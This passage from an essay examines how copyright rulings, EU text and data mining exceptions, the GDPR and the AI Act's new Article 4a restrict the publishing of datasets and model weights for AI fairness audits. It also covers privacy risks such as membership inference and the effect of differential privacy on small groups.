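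The same legal risk discourages disclosure. In 2013 Google released word2vec, a toolkit that represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear around it. Google had trained it on Google News articles, which it had licensed from news agencies after one of them sued. Three years later, researchers found that word2vec completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Google had published the toolkit but not the articles, so outsiders could not check which outlets contributed to the pattern, or retrain the model with other articles added. Levendowski adds that a company that has trained on works without permission has another reason to keep its dataset secret, since a published dataset would be evidence against it.

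Copyright also favours firms that already have data. Carroll's summary cites Facebook as a company that can build huge datasets of its own and IBM as one that can buy them. A newcomer hoping to win customers with a less biased product can do neither, and has to make do with the Enron emails and Wikipedia.

Copyright also affects the choice of test data. Gender Shades tested face-analysis systems on photographs of members of parliament, partly because governments post these under permissive licences. That made the test set legally safe, but it contains only adult politicians, so it cannot be used to measure how the systems perform on children.

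Levendowski's remedy is fair use, the US doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted works without the owner's permission. If courts accepted training as fair use, developers could add works by and about people who are underrepresented in the free sources, and they would have less reason to fear disclosing that they had used them.

### Whether wider access would make data fairer

Levendowski's main example, word2vec, partly counts against her argument, because the articles it was trained on were copyrighted, professionally edited and properly licensed, and the result was still sexist. Developers have since used far more material, without waiting for the courts, by training language models on huge collections of web pages. Enron's emails are now a negligible share of the data, but web pages contain prejudice too, and as Casper and colleagues noted, auditors have found hateful material in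 widely used datasets. For Levendowski's proposal to work, someone has to choose works that fill a known gap, and fair use would permit developers to do this without giving them a reason to.

Copyright is also irrelevant to many of the systems that people most want to audit. For example, the bias in a model that assesses benefits claims comes from officials' past decisions, so training the model on copyrighted novels or photographs would not correct it.

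Some people whose work would fill the gaps in datasets may not want it used, but if fair use applies, developers don't need their permission. Levendowski cites the writer Nabil Hassein, who argues that Black people will not benefit if face recognition gets better at recognising them, and who objects to taking marginalised people's work to diversify datasets.

The part of her argument about secrecy has held up better, as the history of a dataset called Books3 shows further on.

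### Fair use and the training cases

A US court that considers a fair use defence weighs four factors:

1. The purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.
2. The nature of the work. Creative works get more protection than factual ones.
3. How much of the work the user took.
4. The effect on the market for the work.

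Levendowski argues that all four fair use factors favour training. In her view, the purpose is new because a program analyses how people use words, whereas people read for pleasure. On the second factor, she treats even a novel as a factual example of human writing. She also argues that the developer needs whole works and that the new purpose outweighs any loss of licence fees. Carroll finds most of this persuasive, but objects that Levendowski counts the purpose twice, because the second factor concerns the work itself and not what the borrower does with it.

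No court had ruled on the question when she wrote. Two federal judges in California did so in the same week of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training the Claude models on books and scanning printed books that the company had bought were both fair use. But he held that it was not fair use for Anthropic to download more than seven million pirated books to keep as a permanent library. The company settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, dates the approval of the settlement to July 2026. Lawful training therefore does not excuse a dataset builder who got the works unlawfully.

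In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the other judge also found for the developer, but on the narrower ground that the thirteen authors had offered no meaningful evidence that Meta's Llama models hurt sales of their books. He thought training without permission would be illegal in many cases, because a model can flood the market with competing works, a harm known as market dilution.

The law professor Sag (2026) argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that the two decisions apply settled law. He says that for two decades courts have allowed technical copying that does not convey an author's expression to a new audience, unless it significantly harms the market. He rejects market dilution as a collective and speculative harm that copyright, a set of individual rights, is poorly suited to address.

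The only appellate ruling, however, rejected a fair use defence. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in each court opinion. ROSS, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from opinions. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a question and four to six passages labelled from great to irrelevant. The contractor used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, decided on 29 September 2026, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit that the headnotes are original enough for copyright and that the use was not fair, because ROSS used them for a very similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with Westlaw.

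Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) notes that this case, unlike most pending ones, does not involve generative AI. ROSS's product only returned passages that judges had already written. Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, argues that the court's fair use analysis should worry generative AI defendants. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, copyright lawyers expect parties in the generative AI cases to test the ruling's reasoning almost immediately.

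Auditors have less reason to worry about the ruling than start-ups do. An auditor who copies headnotes to check whether a legal search engine serves some clients worse is not selling a substitute for Westlaw. But Levendowski also hoped that fair use would help start-ups compete with dominant firms by offering less biased systems. A start-up that trains on a dominant firm's own material for that purpose now looks similar to ROSS, which may weaken its fair use defence.

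In the largest pending case, The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI in New York. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, and that on 2 November 2026 both sides were still waiting for a ruling on fair use. The US government has filed a brief on OpenAI's side. Congress is considering several bills but has passed none, and the White House wants it to leave the question to the courts. In late November, *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) still described the legality of training as unsettled.

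### Whether fair use covers publishing a dataset

Even if OpenAI wins, the ruling may not help anyone who wants to post training data. In 2019, Carroll readily agreed that a developer may copy whole works for training, but found it harder to say how much of the data people seeking accountability could make public. He wished Levendowski had specified a limit, and the training cases since then have not set one either.

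Sag's principle suggests that posting full works is much harder to defend than training on them. Training may be fair because it does not convey the author's expression to a new audience, whereas posting the works does. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, makes a similar distinction in a brief it asked to file in the OpenAI case. According to Rijo, the foundation thinks that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not.

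The four fair use factors limit what a researcher can release but do not rule out every release. Exposing bias is a good purpose in law, because the statute lists criticism and research among its examples of fair use. The amount copied is a problem when whole works are released, because an auditor can usually demonstrate stereotypes with excerpts. The market effect depends on the material, since a free copy of a recent novel replaces a sale but a free copy of a ten-year-old forum post probably does not. A US researcher can therefore fairly safely publish labels, word counts, a model's score for each item and short quotations that illustrate a finding. Publishing 50,000 complete news photographs would be much riskier, even if a judge approved of the purpose.

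### Europe's exceptions for text and data mining

European law relies less on judges' discretion. The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. Member states write the exceptions into national law, sometimes with additions. The UK left the EU before the deadline for adopting them and has its own, older rule.

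| Rule | Who may copy, and why | Main conditions | May they pass the copies on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 3 | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, for scientific research | Lawful access and secure storage; owners cannot opt out | No right to publish, but they may keep copies to verify results |
| EU, Article 4 | Anyone, for any purpose | Lawful access; the owner has not reserved the right | No, and they may keep copies only as long as the mining requires |
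| Germany's version of Article 3 | As Article 3 | Sharing only for non-commercial purposes | Yes, to a defined group of joint researchers and to individuals who check the quality of the research, until that work ends |
| UK | Anyone, for non-commercial research | Lawful access | Only with the owner's permission |

Both EU exceptions cover copying but not communication to the public, which includes posting a work online. Article 3 would allow the university team in the earlier example to download and analyse its photographs, but not to post them. Most lawyers accept that mining includes at least some AI training, and the EU's AI Act implies the same by requiring developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs under Article 4.

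The leading case concerns LAION, a German non-profit that publishes datasets of image links with captions. To build one with almost six billion entries, it downloaded each image, used software to check that the caption matched, and published the link and caption without the image. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued over the download of one of his images from the website of a picture agency whose terms forbade automated downloading. In September 2024 a Hamburg court ruled for LAION under the research exception. It counted building a dataset as research because others could use the dataset to gain knowledge, even though some of those users were companies.

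A higher court in Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025. It held that the general exception also covered the download, because the agency had not stated its reservation in a form that machines could read at the time. It allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Both judgments favour people who build datasets in Europe, but they concern a copy that LAION made and did not publish, so neither court had to decide whether LAION could have posted the photograph itself.

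Creative Commons, the non-profit behind Wikipedia's licence, submitted *Key Issues* (2026) to a European Commission consultation on 19 October. It asks the EU to clarify that Article 3 includes a right to communicate research datasets to the public, so that others can reproduce the results. It also wants a mandatory research exception that contracts and technical locks cannot override and that does not exclude commercial partners. It says Article 4 lacks an agreed standard for opting out, and proposes one, along with an EU register.

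A right to share datasets would solve the problem for audits, but rights holders reasonably object that commercial developers could download a public dataset as easily as researchers can. This has already happened with links, since Stability AI trained its image generator Stable Diffusion on LAION's data. Germany's rule on quality checks is a narrower alternative that would meet much of the need. It lets a named auditor receive the actual photographs and requires the team to end the access once the check is over. It would not help members of the public who want to look at the data.

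### Publishing links instead of works

A dataset of links avoids most of the difficulty of republishing. The ImageNet project, whose pictures many developers have used to train image recognition, took this approach years before LAION. Levendowski notes that the project disclaims copyright in the pictures, offers the public thumbnails and web addresses, and compares itself to an image search engine, which US courts have found to be fair use. In the EU, linking to a page that the owner has made freely available does not normally infringe copyright. Linking to a pirated copy can infringe if the person who posts the link knows or should know that the copy is pirated, and courts presume that people who link for profit know this.

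Distributing a dataset as links moves the legal burden to users, who have to download the pictures themselves and need a legal basis for doing so. A European university can rely on Article 3. A newspaper running the same audit is not a research organisation, so it has to use Article 4 and leave out every picture whose owner has opted out. It would therefore test the system on different data from the university.

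The links also stop working when websites close or owners delete pictures, and an address may later lead to a different picture from the one the researchers saw. Nobody can then repeat the original test exactly. The losses can also distort a fairness result if they affect one group more than another, as in these invented figures for a face-recognition test set.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
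| Photographs at publication | 800 | 200 |
| Errors | 40, or 5% | 20, or 10% |
| Photographs three years later | 760 | 120 |
| Errors | 38, or 5% | 6, or 5% |

In this example, many of group B's pictures came from small personal websites that have since closed. These were also the older, blurrier pictures on which the system made most of its mistakes. An auditor who downloads the remaining pictures will therefore find no gap, even though the system has not changed. A developer can reduce the damage by publishing a fingerprint of each file, a short code computed from its contents, so that users can at least tell whether a picture has changed. Publishing the system's result for every picture helps more, because the error rates can still be calculated after the pictures disappear. The publisher may also have to withdraw the list of links itself, as LAION did with its largest dataset in 2023.

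### The removal of Books3

Some developers published the works themselves. In 2020 the programmer Shawn Presser posted Books3, the full text of about 197,000 books from a pirate site, to give independent developers the kind of data he believed large companies were using. EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, included it in the Pile, a larger public collection, and Meta named Books3 as a source for its first LLaMA model.

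Because anyone could download Books3, outsiders could check what was in it. In 2023 the journalist Alex Reisner identified most of the titles and published a search tool that let authors check whether their books were included. Authors used this information to support lawsuits. An auditor could have used the same file to see which countries, languages or kinds of author were missing. In August 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group got the site that hosted Books3 to take it down.

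The removal stopped the infringement at that address, but models trained on the books stayed in use and private copies continued to circulate. Researchers who want to study the link between those books and those models can no longer get the data lawfully. The developers who had been most open about their sources were the easiest to sue. Meta's paper on Llama 2, from July 2023, described the training data only in general terms. Competition may explain the lack of detail as well as copyright does, but it is what we would expect if Levendowski's argument is right. The EU now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish at least a summary of their training content.

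The writers whose books were in the file would describe its removal differently. None of them had agreed to give their books away, and they do not have to do so just because a fairness researcher is interested in the collection.

### Whether weights contain copies

A developer that cannot publish its training data may still want to publish the model's weights. Whether it can depends partly on whether the weights contain copies of the works in that data. Nobody can read a novel directly from the weights, and most works affect them only slightly. But a model may memorise a text that appeared many times in training, and will then continue it word for word from the opening lines. A study of open-weight language models by A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few books almost completely, including the first Harry Potter novel, but that the models had not memorised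 most of the books tested.

Within a week in November 2025, two European courts reached different answers on whether a model's weights can be a copy of a copyrighted work. In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple requests. The court concluded that the model had memorised the lyrics and that this made its weights a copy of them. It held that the exception for text and data mining did not apply, because keeping the lyrics in the model went beyond analysing them. The ruling was open to appeal.

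Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, whose weights the public could download. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it could not show that any training had taken place in Britain. It still argued that the weights were an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, but held that these weights were not one because they had never stored Getty's photographs. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty has appealed against this ruling, and that the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026. Because Getty dropped the claim about training, the appeal cannot settle whether training a model in Britain would be lawful.

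In 2026 the Munich court went further, ruling for GEMA against Suno, a US company whose model generates songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), from a branch of the British journalists' union, reports that the court found Suno had infringed copyright in six songs in four ways: copying them for training in the United States, memorising them in the model, offering the model to the public, and producing outputs that reproduced them. The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards some of the original and still counts as a copy. It applied US law to the training and rejected fair use, after finding that Suno got the songs by circumventing YouTube's download restrictions.

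The Munich and London courts disagree, but they also had different facts before them. The Freelance sees a direct contradiction between their rulings. ChatGPT and Suno's model had reproduced the works in question, while the English judge found that Stable Diffusion did not store any. A British court might well decide differently about a language model that reproduces whole songs. In *Kadrey*, the plaintiffs could not get Llama to produce more than about 50 words of their books, so the US judge did not have to decide what would follow if it had memorised them.

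The most troubling part of the Suno case for someone who wants to post weights is the finding that offering a model communicates the songs in it to the public. The court barred Suno from producing close imitations of the six songs, according to The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*. A company that runs its model on its own servers can filter the outputs, which might be enough to comply with such an order. A university that has posted weights cannot filter outputs on other people's computers or get the copies back. An adviser to the EU's highest court has also suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model gives answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. Developers cannot safely assume that only their home law applies, since the Munich court accepted jurisdiction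 over an American company's training in America.

The risk is much smaller for many of the models that fairness auditors care about. A model that scores benefit claims from a table of facts, for example, has no songs in its training data. Developers of language models can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the training data. Before release, they can also prompt the model with the openings of well-known works to see whether it continues them. Failing to extract a text is only weak evidence that it is absent, because other prompts might still produce it. Queries cannot prove a system fair for the same reason. The safest course is to train only on works that are out of copyright or under a free licence, but that limits the developer to the narrow sources that Levendowski warned about.

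### The case for consent and payment

Rights holders do not accept that fairness, or any other public benefit, entitles developers to use their work. Their basic claim is that they own the work, and that a writer who puts an article on the web is inviting people to read it, not agreeing that a company may copy it to build a product. News publishers argue that no such implied licence exists in their brief of 23 October 2026 in the OpenAI case, which is described in PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

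They also object to how developers got the works. The lawyer Maxwell Pritt told a Senate hearing in 2025 that AI companies were running "the largest domestic piracy of intellectual property in our nation's history". A reader who downloads a pirated novel breaks the law, and it is hard to see why a wealthy company that downloads millions of them should be treated better. The settlement in *Bartz* suggests that this is their strongest complaint in law as well as in common sense.

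AI systems trained on authors' work can also compete with them. The novelist David Baldacci told the same hearing that when he learned an AI system could generate storylines like his, he felt as if someone had stolen everything he had ever created. Carroll mentions a related argument by the legal scholar Ben Sobel, that the market factor should weigh against training when a developer uses creative works to build a system that produces competing ones. An author in that position is not paid for the training and then has to compete with the result.

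Rights holders also argue that developers could pay for training data. Google licensed news articles long before the current models existed. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use* describes how Thomson Reuters made this case against ROSS. Thomson Reuters had refused ROSS a licence, and ROSS got the content through a contractor anyway. Thomson Reuters argued that ROSS could have trained on the court opinions it already had. It also argued that the copying harmed an emerging market in licences for training data, which can hardly develop if courts let developers take the same material for free.

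Sag replies that copyright has never given owners control over markets for transformative uses. He also argues that existing deals do not prove that a broader market exists, because a company may buy a licence just to get access to an archive or avoid a lawsuit. In his view, licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. Requiring payment might also entrench the largest firms, as Levendowski feared. The White House has suggested that Congress consider a voluntary system in which rights holders negotiate collectively, as they do in the music industry. That would reduce the cost of finding each owner, but small developers and academic auditors would still need money to pay for licences.

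Rights holders and auditors both want access to training records. Authors cannot claim payment without knowing whether a developer used their work, and the TRAIN Act, a bill before Congress, would let them check those records. The records could also help an auditor find the source of a bias, but the bill would give access only to copyright holders.

The argument that licensing is impossible is much weaker for test data than for training data, because a useful fairness test may need only a few thousand photographs or recordings, while a language model may be trained on billions of pages. A developer can pay people to make the test material and put the right to republish it in the contract. The developer can then post the works themselves, and an auditor in any country can run the same test years later without relying on fair use, a research exception or a working link.

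## Personal data and the need for demographic labels

A contract can settle the copyright in a test photograph, but the person pictured has separate rights under data protection law, as do the claimants and defendants in a table of past decisions. Calculating a false positive rate for each ethnic group requires knowing people's ethnicity, and European law restricts the recording of ethnicity more tightly than almost any other personal detail. In *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, van Bekkum (2024) treats this as a conflict between non-discrimination law and data protection law. Leaving ethnicity out of the table hides any unfairness without preventing it, because a model can still infer ethnicity from postcodes.

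### Article 9 of the GDPR

Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. Processing includes collecting, storing, analysing and publishing. The categories, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, cover a person's race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, health, genes, sex life and sexual orientation, along with biometric data used to identify them. Europeans have reason to be wary of such records, because in the 1940s the German occupiers of the Netherlands used population registers that included religion to find Jews to deport.

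These categories only partly match the grounds on which EU law bans discrimination. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) quotes the grounds in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, some of which appear below.

| Trait | Named in the Charter's ban on discrimination | Restricted by Article 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnic origin | Yes | Yes |
| Religion or belief | Yes | Yes |
| Disability | Yes | Yes, as health data |
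| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | No |
| Age | Yes | No |
| Language | Yes | No |
| Property | Yes | No |

An auditor can compare men with women, or older people with younger ones, under the GDPR's ordinary rules, which require a lawful basis. Comparing people by ethnicity or disability also requires a special exception.

Article 9 has ten exceptions, of which four could plausibly cover a fairness audit. Explicit consent is the simplest, but people must give it freely, which is doubtful when a benefits office asks claimants whose payments it controls. They can also withdraw it later. Another exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, but few people publish their medical history. Scientific research and statistics can qualify if EU or national law provides for them and the researchers use safeguards such as pseudonymisation (replacing names with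 codes). A substantial public interest can also qualify, but only on the basis of such a law. Journalists may have further exemptions, which vary by country.

Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 specifically allows an organisation to process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of treatment, provided it does not use the data to make decisions about the individuals. DWP's main obstacle in testing its benefits model was therefore probably that too few flagged claimants had answered its optional questions, rather than the law.

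Article 9 of the GDPR covers inferred traits as well as disclosed ones. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required officials' declarations of interests to be published online, including the name of a spouse or partner. The Court held that publishing the name counted as processing special-category data, because readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. By the same reasoning, an auditor who infers people's ethnicity from their surnames needs an exception, as does one who asks them.

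### What the AI Act now permits

The EU's AI Act originally dealt with the conflict in Article 10(5). The old text, preserved in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, let providers of high-risk AI systems process special categories of personal data when this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A provider is the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market. High-risk systems include many of those used in recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. The provision did not cover a bank that bought its credit model, or the developer of a system outside the high-risk list.

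The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since replaced Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The regulation began as the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the EU's digital laws, which also has a part on data protection. Article 4a extends the permission to providers of all AI systems and models, and to deployers, the organisations that use them. The regulation's preamble gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences, whose biases can shut some groups out of public services. It also declares bias detection a substantial public interest, which ties the permission to the matching exception in Article 9 of the GDPR.

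How easily developers should be able to use this permission was in dispute. The EU's data protection authorities asked in January 2026 that such processing remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, as the National Law Review reports. Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, describes the final deal as reinstating the strict standard. Anyone relying on Article 4a has to meet six conditions:

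- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and the holder applies up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the holder documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The holder deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
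- The holder's records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

Permission to process the data therefore does not cover publishing them. The ban on access by other parties rules out an open repository and, read literally, gated access too. It is less clear whether a contractor working on the provider's instructions counts as another party. Universities and newspapers that neither build nor use the system cannot rely on Article 4a, so they need consent or one of the other exceptions.

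The deletion rule also prevents anyone from rerunning an audit on the deleted data, so a developer who retrains the model a year later may have to collect the labels again. It is unclear when the duty to delete begins, because the AI Act does not define bias, as Meding points out, and the COMPAS dispute showed that a system can pass one measure of bias and fail another. A cautious developer will choose its measures before collecting the labels and write down what result would count as a correction.

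The developer can still publish its method, its code and a table of error rates by group, as long as nobody can identify an individual from the table. Outsiders would have to trust that the counts are accurate.

Most developers who are now allowed to look for bias are not required to, because Article 4a creates no duty for systems outside the high-risk category. Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias under Article 10, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for many systems to 2027 and 2028. Discrimination law applies in the meantime, but a firm that prefers not to know its error rates by ethnicity can often avoid measuring them.

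### The data protection proposals

The part of the omnibus that would amend the GDPR is still a proposal. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that data would not necessarily count as personal for one organisation just because another could identify the people in them. Digital Watch's *EU drops revised GDPR personal data definition amid regulatory pressure* reports that national governments removed this change from their draft. On 21 October 2026, they announced a common position that keeps the existing definition (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* adds that the position includes standards for pseudonymisation and safeguards under which developers could use sensitive data to train AI.

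Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), from the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, is more critical. In his account, the governments would let companies with a "legitimate interest" train AI on personal data without pseudonymising it, though people could object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Negotiations on a final text can start once the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February.

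None of this would do much for fairness audits. Under the Commission's original text on sensitive data in AI development, developers would have had to avoid collecting such data and remove any they found, unless removal took disproportionate effort. That would help a company whose web data happen to mention people's illnesses, but an auditor wants complete and accurate demographic labels.

Even the narrower definition would have done little to help someone who wanted to post a dataset. Under a 2025 ruling by the Court of Justice, pseudonymised data may already fall outside the definition for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. But anyone could read a file on a public website, including an employer, neighbour or former spouse who may know enough to recognise someone in it.

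### When weights count as personal data

A developer might avoid these problems by keeping the dataset private and publishing only the weights. In 2024 the Hamburg data protection authority supported this approach for language models, arguing that their weights do not store personal data. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a more cautious view in its Opinion 28/2024.

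According to the Board, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so authorities must judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data about any person in the training data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of someone obtaining such data through queries, even by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model built to reproduce a person's data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot count as anonymous.

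This test is harder to meet for published weights than for a model kept in-house. The Board tells authorities to consider who can access the model, and a developer who posts weights cannot know who will attack them or how. Developers can support a claim of anonymity by documenting how they chose and cleaned the data, what they did to limit memorisation, and which attacks they tried. In its 2025 guidance, the French authority also recommends testing models with such attacks, and says that a system built around a non-anonymous model may fall outside the GDPR if its safeguards make extraction sufficiently unlikely. This does not help a developer who posts the weights, because users can remove the safeguards.

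If the weights count as personal data, the developer needs a lawful basis for publishing them, and an Article 9 exception if they reveal something like ethnicity or illness. People in the training data could ask for erasure, which may require retraining the model and would not remove their data from copies others had already downloaded. Organisations that deploy the model would also have to make appropriate checks on whether its developer trained it lawfully.

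Publishing a model can reveal its training records. Some models, such as nearest-neighbour models, contain the records themselves because they make predictions by looking up the most similar past cases. Language models can also memorise parts of their training text. Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorised and found that 604 were copied from its training data. One of these included a person's name, address and phone number.

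An attacker can also test whether a particular person was in the training data, which is called membership inference. Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, so the attacker enters the person's details and compares the model's confidence with its confidence for similar people who were not in the data. This can be harmful even if it reveals nothing else. If a benefits office trained a model only on people it had investigated for fraud, anyone who finds out that a neighbour was in the data also finds out that the neighbour was investigated.

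Kulynych and colleagues (2022) showed in *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks* that these attacks, which try to determine whether a person's data was used to train a model, can succeed more often against some groups than others. Minorities may be at greater risk, because when a group has only a few members in the data, a model may learn more about each of them.

### Protecting the people in a release

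Most publishers start by removing names, addresses and identity numbers, but this often fails to hide who people are. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that a five-digit postcode, date of birth and sex were enough to single out 87% of Americans. Replacing birth dates with age bands and postcodes with regions reduces the risk, but an auditor may need the exact values. Rudin and colleagues could challenge ProPublica's account of COMPAS only because they had defendants' ages in detail. ProPublica had also published names and dates of birth from public records in Florida, but a European publisher could seldom do the same.

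A table of counts is safer than individual records, but small groups remain a problem. If a table shows that a model flagged all three honest claimants from one minority, anyone who knows that a particular person is among the three learns that the model flagged that person. Publishers therefore often leave out figures for groups below a minimum size. They also have to stop readers from working out the missing figure by subtraction. If a table gives 143 wrongly flagged claimants in total, with 110 in one group, 30 in another and the last group left blank, readers can tell that the missing figure is 3, so the publisher has to hide a second figure too.

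Small groups are also hard to measure. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) excludes any group with fewer than 25 people from its test because the group's error rates would be unstable. Privacy is another reason to leave small groups out, but the people left out may be the ones a model treats worst. A report should at least name the groups it omitted and give the reason.

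Synthetic data are invented records that a program generates after learning the patterns in real ones. They are useful for checking that audit code works but much less reliable as evidence of discrimination, because an audit of synthetic records measures the relationship between group and outcome that the generator learned. If the real data contained few minority cases, the generator may have removed a real gap or created a false one. Synthetic records also don't automatically protect privacy. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022), in *Synthetic Data*, found that they either left some people open to inference attacks or lost much of their usefulness, and that it was hard to predict which would happen.

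Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee, which the other methods lack by themselves. The publisher adds random noise to each result, so that the output would look much the same whether or not any one person was in the dataset. Take two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one person's record, and any set *S* of possible results. A method *M* is differentially private at level ε (epsilon) if:

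Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) is in *S*]

A smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 1, one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most 2.7. At ε = 0.1, the limit is 1.1.

Developers can apply the same idea to weights by limiting each example's influence during training and adding noise to every update. This restricts membership inference but reduces accuracy, and Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) found in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* that accuracy falls most for underrepresented groups. If a developer deploys an ordinary model but publishes a version trained this way for scrutiny, auditors examine a different model from the one in use, possibly with a different bias.

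### What the noise does to a small group

Suppose a benefits dataset includes 60 honest claimants from a minority group, and the model flags 15 of them, a false positive rate of 25%. The publisher releases the 60 unchanged and protects the 15 with Laplace noise, a random number that is usually close to zero but occasionally large. Adding or removing one person changes the count by at most one, so the noise needs a standard deviation of √2/ε, where a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. That is 1.4 people at ε = 1 and 14 people at ε = 0.1, or about 2.4 and 24 percentage points on the false positive rate.

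| Honest claimants in the group | Wrongly flagged | Noise in the rate at ε = 1 | Noise in the rate at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15 | 2.4 points | 24 points |
| 600 | 150 | 0.24 points | 2.4 points |
| 6,000 | 1,500 | 0.02 points | 0.24 points |

The noise in the count is the same for every group, so it barely affects a large majority's rate but can make a small minority's rate meaningless. If the model wrongly flags 25% of the minority and 12.5% of the majority, then at ε = 0.1 the minority's published rate has a 24% chance of being 12.5% or lower, which would hide the gap or reverse it. The minority's published count has an 11% chance of being below zero.

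At ε = 1 the audit still works. The chance that the noise hides the gap falls to about 1 in 3,600. If the group of 60 is a sample from a larger population, chance alone gives the rate a standard error of 5.6 percentage points, and the noise raises this only to about 6.1.

However, ε covers everything the publisher releases about a person, so the values for each release are added together. An auditor may want selection rates, false positive rates and precision, each at several cutoffs. If ten counts include the same person and the publisher wants a total ε of 1, each count gets 0.1, and the error in the minority's rates is again 24 points. Publishers often accept a higher total, which gives weaker privacy. The US Census Bureau used a total of 19.61 for the population figures that states use to draw electoral districts after the 2020 census.

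To protect minorities and still report on them, an agency can publish a few counts chosen in advance or combine several years of data. Ten years of claims would turn a group of 60 into one of about 600 and reduce an error of 24 points to 2.4. The agency could also merge several minorities into one category, but this might hide a fault that affects only one of them. Where exact figures matter, it can let approved auditors work on the real records in a secure research environment. In every case it should publish the ε it used, because otherwise readers cannot tell a real difference from noise.

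### Two face datasets

Adding noise is little help with photographs, because a face blurred enough to protect someone is not much use for testing face recognition. The alternative is to ask people for permission. Of two companies that set out to reduce bias in computer vision, one asked and the other did not.

IBM released Diversity in Faces in January 2019, after the Gender Shades study had found that commercial systems, including IBM's, made more mistakes on darker-skinned women. The dataset covered almost a million photographs from Flickr, with measurements of facial features and estimates of age, sex and skin colour. The photographers had posted their pictures under Creative Commons licences, which settle some of the copyright questions but do not cover the consent of the people shown. In March 2019, NBC News reported that IBM had not asked those people for consent. IBM offered to remove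 photographs on request, but it did not publish a list of them, so people could not easily find out whether they were included.

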